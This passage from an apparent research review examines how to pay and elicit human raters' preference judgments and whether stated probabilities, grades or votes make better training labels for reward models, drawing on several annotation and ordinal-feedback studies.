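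Scoring a rater against her own later choice avoids depending on other people's tastes, but it lets her control the outcome. Suppose she gives writer X a 70% chance of being her later choice over writer Y, reads 20 more stories by each, and will receive $5 minus $5 times the squared error. Choosing X costs her 45 cents and choosing Y costs $2.45, so she earns $2 more by claiming that she still prefers X. If she plans ahead, she can say 100% at the start, choose X at the end and keep the whole $5. To prevent this, the later choice would need real consequences that matter more to her than the bonus, such as receiving a book by the writer she chooses. Alternatively, she could choose between new stories without knowing who wrote them, which makes cheating harder. But the right answer would then be the share of stories on which she expects X to win, not how likely she thinks X is to be the better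 writer overall.

Paying raters also can't reveal preferences they don't have. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* places raters' answers on a spectrum from genuine preferences to "non-attitudes", which are answers people give without holding any opinion. Danz and colleagues question whether people have exact probabilities in mind. At best, a bonus might persuade a rater with no opinion to read until she forms one.

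### Paying annotators to agree with themselves

Work in 2025 on paying preference annotators focused on motivating effort. The basic difficulty, according to *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), is that annotators differ from each other and there is no true label to check them against. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose giving annotators some comparisons twice and paying them by how often their two choices match.

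In Liu and colleagues' model, an annotator judges some share of the comparisons carefully and flips a coin for the rest. The usual check is to compare her labels with an expert's. Suppose the comparisons are so close that careful annotators and experts each pick the more popular response 60% of the time. A fully careful annotator then agrees with the expert on 52% of comparisons, and one who is careful 80% of the time agrees on 51.6%. These rates are almost impossible to tell apart. When comparisons are repeated, if a fully careful annotator makes the same choice again 99% of the time, one who is careful 80% of the time does so 89% of the time. For three of the four preference datasets that Liu and colleagues examined, even an ideal expert would have to inspect roughly 100 to 500 labels per annotator.

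The advantage depends on careful people being consistent. If they repeated their earlier choices only 58.6% of the time, as people did with "slightly better" judgments in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the two rates would be 58.6% and 56.9%, and the advantage would mostly disappear. Careless people also may not choose at random. Someone who always picks the longer response will match her earlier choices every time without reading anything.

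Liu and colleagues also compare two kinds of contract. One pays a fixed bonus to annotators who pass a consistency test, and the other pays in proportion to the share of matching answers. Both make pay depend partly on luck, and people who dislike risk need extra money to accept that, so the company does worse than if it could observe effort directly. With n repeated comparisons, this shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n under proportional pay, but only to 1/√(n log n) under the bonus. Halving it therefore takes about twice as many repeats under proportional pay and nearly four times as many under the bonus. These results are mathematical, with simulations to illustrate them. They assume that annotators work out which level of effort pays best, but the students in Pittsburgh often failed to find the best answer when it was in front of them.

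The scheme would be harder to use with percentages. If the evaluator paid raters for giving similar numbers on both occasions, they would earn the most for the least work by answering 50% each time.

### The warning in the story experiment

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky threatened to reject "unusually different" answers in the story task, which in effect paid raters to agree. A rejected worker could lose more than the flat $5 fee, because rejections lower a worker's approval rate on Mechanical Turk, and the task was open only to people with a rate above 98%. A worker with 100 approved tasks and no rejections would fall below that limit after three rejections.

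Raters couldn't see each other's answers, so they had to guess what was normal. Since the researchers had said they expected most raters to have some idea, a cautious rater might have avoided 50% and given about 60 or 70% to the writer she expected other people to prefer.

This kind of conformity can make a result look stronger without changing the average. Suppose 60 of 100 raters are certain of X and 40 are certain of Y. If the warning makes everyone move halfway towards what they think the group average is, the result depends on their guess:

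| Raters' guess at the group average | Answers | Mean | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning, so no guess | 100% and 0% | 60% | 2.0 |
| 60% | 80% and 30% | 60% | 4.1 |
| 40% | 70% and 20% | 50% | 0 |

A correct guess doubles t because the answers are less spread out, although nobody's opinion has changed. A wrong guess removes the preference entirely.

The researchers excluded people only for other reasons, so nothing suggests that they carried out the threat. But a warning can influence people even if nobody enforces it, and every rater saw this one, so the experiment can't show how much it mattered. The warning covered the grades as well as the percentages, so it doesn't obviously favour either method. Future studies could limit the warning to failed attention checks, which the same sentence in the instructions also mentioned, or show it to a random half of the raters and compare the spread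 of the two groups' answers.

### Why paying for coherence would weaken the check

An evaluator can always check coherence, but rewarding it would encourage raters to get their second answer by subtracting the first from 100%. Suppose the evaluator pays a bonus for every pair of answers that totals between 90 and 110%. A rater who subtracts would always earn the bonus. A careful rater who considers each question afresh would earn it only 52% of the time if her answers had independent errors of 10 points, and 28% of the time if the errors were 20 points.

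Raters would soon learn to subtract their first answer from 100% to get the second, and nearly all totals would be 100%. The evaluator could then no longer use the totals to find people who had misunderstood the question, or to notice that the wording favours the system named first. That bias would still affect the first answer, and averaging the two directions would no longer remove it, because a first answer 7 points too high would produce a second 7 points too low.

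Threatening to withhold pay from incoherent raters would have the same effect as a bonus. To keep the check informative, an evaluator should pay everyone who completes the task, leave the rule out of the instructions, and put other questions between the two versions.

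## Do stated probabilities make better training labels than choices or grades?

To train an AI system on raters' judgments, developers usually first train a reward model, which is a language model adapted to score responses, and then train the system to produce responses that score highly. The reward model normally learns from choices between two responses to the same prompt. It can also learn from soft labels, which are numbers between 0 and 1, so a rater's percentage could serve directly as a label. SPA's answers can't be used this way because they concern whole systems, so a developer would have to ask raters for the chance that one particular response is better than another.

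### From a percentage to a score

Let g be the reward model's score for response X minus its score for response Y. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the model predicts that X wins with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−g). If the label for the pair is z, training minimises the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −z log p − (1 − z) log(1 − p).

A choice of X gives z = 1, so only the first term of the loss remains. Training then keeps pushing the two scores apart, because the loss falls as p approaches 1. With z = 0.7, the loss is lowest at p = 0.7, where the scores differ by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

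Substituting the formula for p gives a simpler version:

loss = log(1 + e^g) − zg.

The label z appears only once in the loss, multiplied by g, so the loss is linear in z. The average loss over many labels for a pair therefore depends on the labels only through their mean. For any scores, ten raters who each give X a probability of 70% produce the same average loss as seven who vote for X and three who vote for Y.

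Percentages can be less noisy labels than votes, just as one percentage can be worth several votes in an evaluation. Labels between 0 and 1 can't have a larger variance than votes of 0 or 1 with the same average, because squaring a number in this range never makes it bigger.

### What has to be true of the labels

*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) generalizes this argument. Ordinal feedback means labels from any ordered set, such as 0, 0.5 and 1 for "worse", "same" and "better". The paper's only assumption about the labels is that they are unbiased, meaning that the average label for each pair equals the share of the population that prefers X. Every set of labels then gives the same expected loss. The paper also proves that replacing votes with finer labels never increases the Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily a class of models can fit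 random noise. This can lower a theoretical limit on overfitting, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular reward model will improve.

The paper justifies the condition by appealing to the wisdom of crowds. At a competition in England, 787 people guessed the weight of an ox, and their guesses averaged 1,197 pounds, one pound below the true weight. But everyone there was estimating the same quantity, and raters may not be. If all raters are 60% sure of X, they all vote for it, but their percentages average 60% instead of 100%. They fail the condition although nobody has made an error. Training on their votes would push the scores apart without limit, while training on their percentages would produce a gap of 0.41. The better label depends on whether the developer wants to know how many people lean towards X or how sure they are.

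Liu, Pan and colleagues suggest defining the grades in the instructions, so that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would think the first response is better. The label then has the meaning the theory requires, but raters have to predict other people's preferences instead of reporting their own.

Rounding can also break the condition. Suppose 80% of people prefer X and the only labels are 0, 0.5 and 1. If every rater knows the true share and rounds it to the nearest label, they all answer 1, so the labels average 1 instead of 0.8. The labels would average 0.8 if, for example, 60% of raters answered 1 and 40% answered 0.5.

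In their experiments, the condition held by construction. They took a set of about 80,000 response pairs and treated the output of a large existing reward model as the true probability for each pair. They then drew votes and coarser labels at random from those probabilities, and trained two small models on each kind of label. The table shows how often the resulting reward models picked the better response on RewardBench, a separate test set:

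| Training label | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Vote | 76.7% | 82.4% |

Most of the improvement came from adding one middle option to the vote. On held-out pairs from the original data, the type of label made less than a point of difference. No person supplied any of these labels, so the experiment shows how much unbiased soft labels can help, but not whether people's percentages are unbiased.

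Another experiment kept the number of pairs fixed and varied the share of ties. When a quarter of the pairs were ties, Gemma's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.2% to 84.9%, while Llama's barely changed. Training on ties alone failed, because a model can fit them perfectly by giving every response the same score. Some developers still discard this kind of information. According to Liu, Pan and colleagues, the Llama 3 team collected four grades of preference, then merged the top two and discarded the others.

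### What biased answers do to the scores

Percentages that drift towards 50% also break the condition. In the misreading model with d = 0.1, a rater who believes 80% says 74% on average. The score gap that a reward model learns from her answers shrinks from 1.39 to 1.05, and stronger beliefs lose proportionally more:

| Belief | Average answer | Gap from belief | Gap from answer | Share of gap kept |
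|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58% | 0.41 | 0.32 | 80% |
| 80% | 74% | 1.39 | 1.05 | 75% |
| 95% | 86% | 2.94 | 1.82 | 62% |
| 99% | 89% | 4.60 | 2.11 | 46% |

Even complete certainty would produce a score gap of only 2.2. The better response still gets the higher score, so a test that only counts correct rankings could miss the problem. A system trained on these scores would get too little credit for its clearest improvements compared with its doubtful ones, and more data would not help.

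A developer who knew d could undo the bias by subtracting d from each answer and dividing the result by 1 − 2d. For the answer of 74%, this gives (0.74 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.8. The correction works on average because the loss is linear in the label, but dividing by 0.8 makes the random errors 25% larger. The developer would also have to measure d, and one value would not suit every rater if some are more cautious than others.

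When raters give extra probability to whichever response the question names first, it does less harm in training labels than in an evaluation of two systems. The reward model scores each response separately, with no information about the order. If the developer randomises the order, the extra probability averages out and only adds noise.

### Turning grades into numbers

Someone has to decide what number a grade such as "slightly better" stands for. One existing method assigns soft labels of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 to four strengths of preference. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that these values are arbitrary and that developers have to choose new ones whenever the grades change. They propose ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories, which learns the boundaries between grades from the data.

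In their main model, the chance that a rater's grade lies above a boundary b is 1/(1 + e^−(g − b)), where g is the score gap between X and Y. Suppose the gap is 2 and the boundaries for "slightly better", "better" and "much better" are 0.5, 1.5 and 3. The rater has an 82% chance of calling X at least "slightly better", a 62% chance of calling it at least "better" and a 27% chance of calling it "much better". Training adjusts the boundaries and the scores together to make the observed grades as probable as possible. The version that performed best overall also made the boundaries symmetrical, so that a slight preference for X mirrors a slight preference for Y.

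Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models on two sets of human judgments, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and tested them on two benchmarks. The symmetrical version beat the hand-set soft labels in 11 of the 12 comparisons, by 0.2 to 12.1 percentage points. It was the best of all six methods in only 7 of the 12, so its lead over other ways of using grades is less dependable. When it ranked two responses wrongly, the average gap between their scores was 0.5, compared with 3.8 for a model trained on plain choices. Part of that difference may only reflect a smaller scale, because the method penalises large boundaries and so discourages large scores.

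Researchers chose the soft labels in this comparison, so the result is evidence against hand-picked numbers, not against percentages stated by raters. But learned boundaries have an advantage that would matter for percentages too. When Afsharrad and colleagues shifted between a quarter and all of the grades by one level, the average score on RewardBench stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original grades, because the boundaries moved with the labels. A reward model that takes percentages at face value can't adjust in this way. A developer could correct a bias that all raters share by sorting percentages into bands and learning the boundaries between them. She would then no longer be assuming that a stated 70% means a 70% probability. The study didn't test this approach.

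In HelpSteer3, the strength of annotators' preferences gives some information about how often another annotator will agree with them. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* reports an audit that compared one held-out annotator with the others. The held-out annotator agreed 96.35% of the time when the others' preferences averaged 1 to 1.5 on a three-point scale, and 100% of the time when they averaged at least 2.5. The difference of 3.65 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of about 3.0 to 4.3.

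The researchers stress that this does not show that the grades are equally spaced or that they are calibrated probabilities. An agreement rate of 96% is far above a soft label of 0.65 or 0.75 for a weak preference, but it is inflated because the audit kept only cases where all the other annotators agreed. By contrast, people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* often failed to repeat their own "slightly better" judgments, so a weak preference can apparently correspond to very different probabilities in different datasets. Perfect agreement across 3,929 human judgments is also suspicious. If someone removed conflicting judgments before the dataset's release, that filtering could have created part of the link between strength and agreement.

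The same study used the grades in direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. In one version, a stronger grade required the preferred response to lead by a larger margin. This change was of limited use by itself. On 800 prompts, this version won 50.6% of comparisons against ordinary DPO with a small model and 54.8% with a larger one, according to an automated judge. The win rates rose to 61.5% and 65.3% only when the researchers also adjusted for the prompt and the length of the response.

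### Shares of votes

The share of votes for X estimates the population's preference without anyone stating a probability, but it takes several raters per pair. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li and colleagues trained language models to act as judges and state the chance that people would prefer one response to another. They compared two ways to divide 50,000 votes: ten on each of 5,000 pairs, or one on each of 50,000 pairs.

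With ten votes per pair, they trained the judge to reproduce the share of votes. With single votes, they rewarded it with 1 − (r − y)², where r is the stated probability and y is 1 or 0 depending on the vote. This is the quadratic score in another form, so the judge does best by stating the true share, even though no single vote reveals it. The judges trained on single votes were more accurate, with an average squared error of 0.076 instead of 0.097 for Gemma 2 9B, and 0.089 instead of, at best, 0.103 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

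Li and colleagues credit the greater variety of prompts, but the training method also changed, so the experiment can't show which was responsible. The votes also came from a language model playing different personas. To compare the judge with people, the researchers used about 1,000 pairs that three human experts had each judged. The Gemma judge agreed with the majority on 73.2% of them, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4. This agreement rate doesn't show whether about 70% of people would prefer a response when the judge gives it a 70% probability.

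They also asked each judge the same question with the responses swapped, as SPA does with people. The two probabilities should add up to 100%. Before training, their sum was off by an average of 34.6 points for Qwen and 22.4 for Gemma. After training on single votes, it was off by an average of 9.6 and 10.3 points, respectively. The training data included every pair in both orders, which encourages this kind of coherence.

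A model can also represent uncertainty without soft labels. The reward model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives each response a probability for every rating on a scale, and it can learn these probabilities from ordinary choices.

If new pairs are more useful than repeated votes, asking one rater per pair for a percentage could give a less noisy label than a vote and leave the rest of the budget for new pairs. This works only if the percentages people give are good enough.

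### Tests of people's own numbers

None of these studies trained a reward model on percentages that people stated about pairs of responses. The closest test of stated probabilities comes from image labelling. In *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022) recruited 248 people to label 1,000 small images, most of them chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed. Participants named the most likely of ten categories, such as truck or frog, and gave its probability. They could do the same for a second category, and they ticked any they thought were definitely wrong.

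Models trained on percentages from about six people per image performed about as well as models trained on votes from about 51. When each training step used one person's label, the cross-entropy loss on held-out images was 1.28 with percentages and 1.29 with votes. Collecting the percentages took more time in total, because each answer took 32 seconds, compared with 1.8 seconds for a vote. Six answers therefore took 192 seconds per image, while 51 votes took about 92. People probably spent most of the 32 seconds on the additional questions, so a single percentage about two responses might take much less time.

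Collins, Bhatt and Weller also tested whether the percentages mattered by ignoring them and dividing the probability evenly between the two categories each person had named. The loss rose only from 1.287 to 1.300, well within the margin of error. They conclude that the percentages are useful, and some of their other measures support this, but most of the benefit seems to have come from letting people name a second category. When raters compare only two responses, a tie button is the equivalent of naming a second category.

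In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) decided against asking for numerical estimates. They showed 480 people images of digits and asked them to answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each digit from 0 to 9. They cite evidence that people are poorly calibrated when they give numbers, and that separate yes-or-no questions make people consider every option. The "unsure" option marks difficult cases without requiring a number. The concern about calibration is weaker for preferences than for digits, because a comparison of two responses has only two choices. They also report that people are very overconfident when they have to produce numerical intervals but show little general overconfidence on two-choice questions.

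Re-labelling images can improve a model just by correcting old mistakes, so Pavlovic and colleagues compared their soft labels with the majority answers from the same people. With about six people per image, soft labels raised accuracy by 0.9 to 6.3 points on images where people disagreed. They did more to improve the match between the model's probabilities and the spread of human answers. On a measure where 0 is a perfect match, the strongest model's error fell from 1.66 to 0.67 for handwritten digits and from 0.91 to 0.48 for artificially ambiguous ones.

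Counting "unsure" as half a "yes" rather than a full one made almost no difference. As in the earlier image experiment, which options a person left open mattered more than how strongly she doubted them. But Pavlovic and colleagues collected no percentages, so their results can't show that "yes", "no" and "unsure" work better than percentages. They also warn against extending the results from digits and small models to language. *Don't Waste a Single Annotation* (2023) instead builds soft labels from a few annotators' self-reported confidence, but it too concerns classification tasks with one correct answer.

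The direct test of individual raters' numbers for preferences between responses used money. Whitfill and Slocum had labellers compare two versions of a model that differed on only three prompts. For each prompt, the labellers chose the better response and said how much the improvement was worth to them. They then said which version they preferred overall. Training on the amounts favoured the version they preferred in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for training on choices. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the amounts matched the overall preference 92% of the time and the choices 33%. The labellers gave both the amounts and the overall preference, so a wish to seem consistent may have made the two agree more often.

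Whitfill and Slocum also trained a full-sized chatbot on more than 25,000 such judgments. On held-out pairs, it favoured the preferred response about as often as a chatbot trained on choices (51.6% against 51.1%). It did better than that chatbot when they weighted the pairs by what the improvement was worth (56.7% against 52.8%), but worse on differences of style (55.6% against 66.7%). On the Arena-Hard benchmark, it won 5.9% of comparisons with GPT-4, up from 3.8%. The amounts helped the chatbot prioritise large improvements, so these gains are not evidence that percentages would help in the same way.
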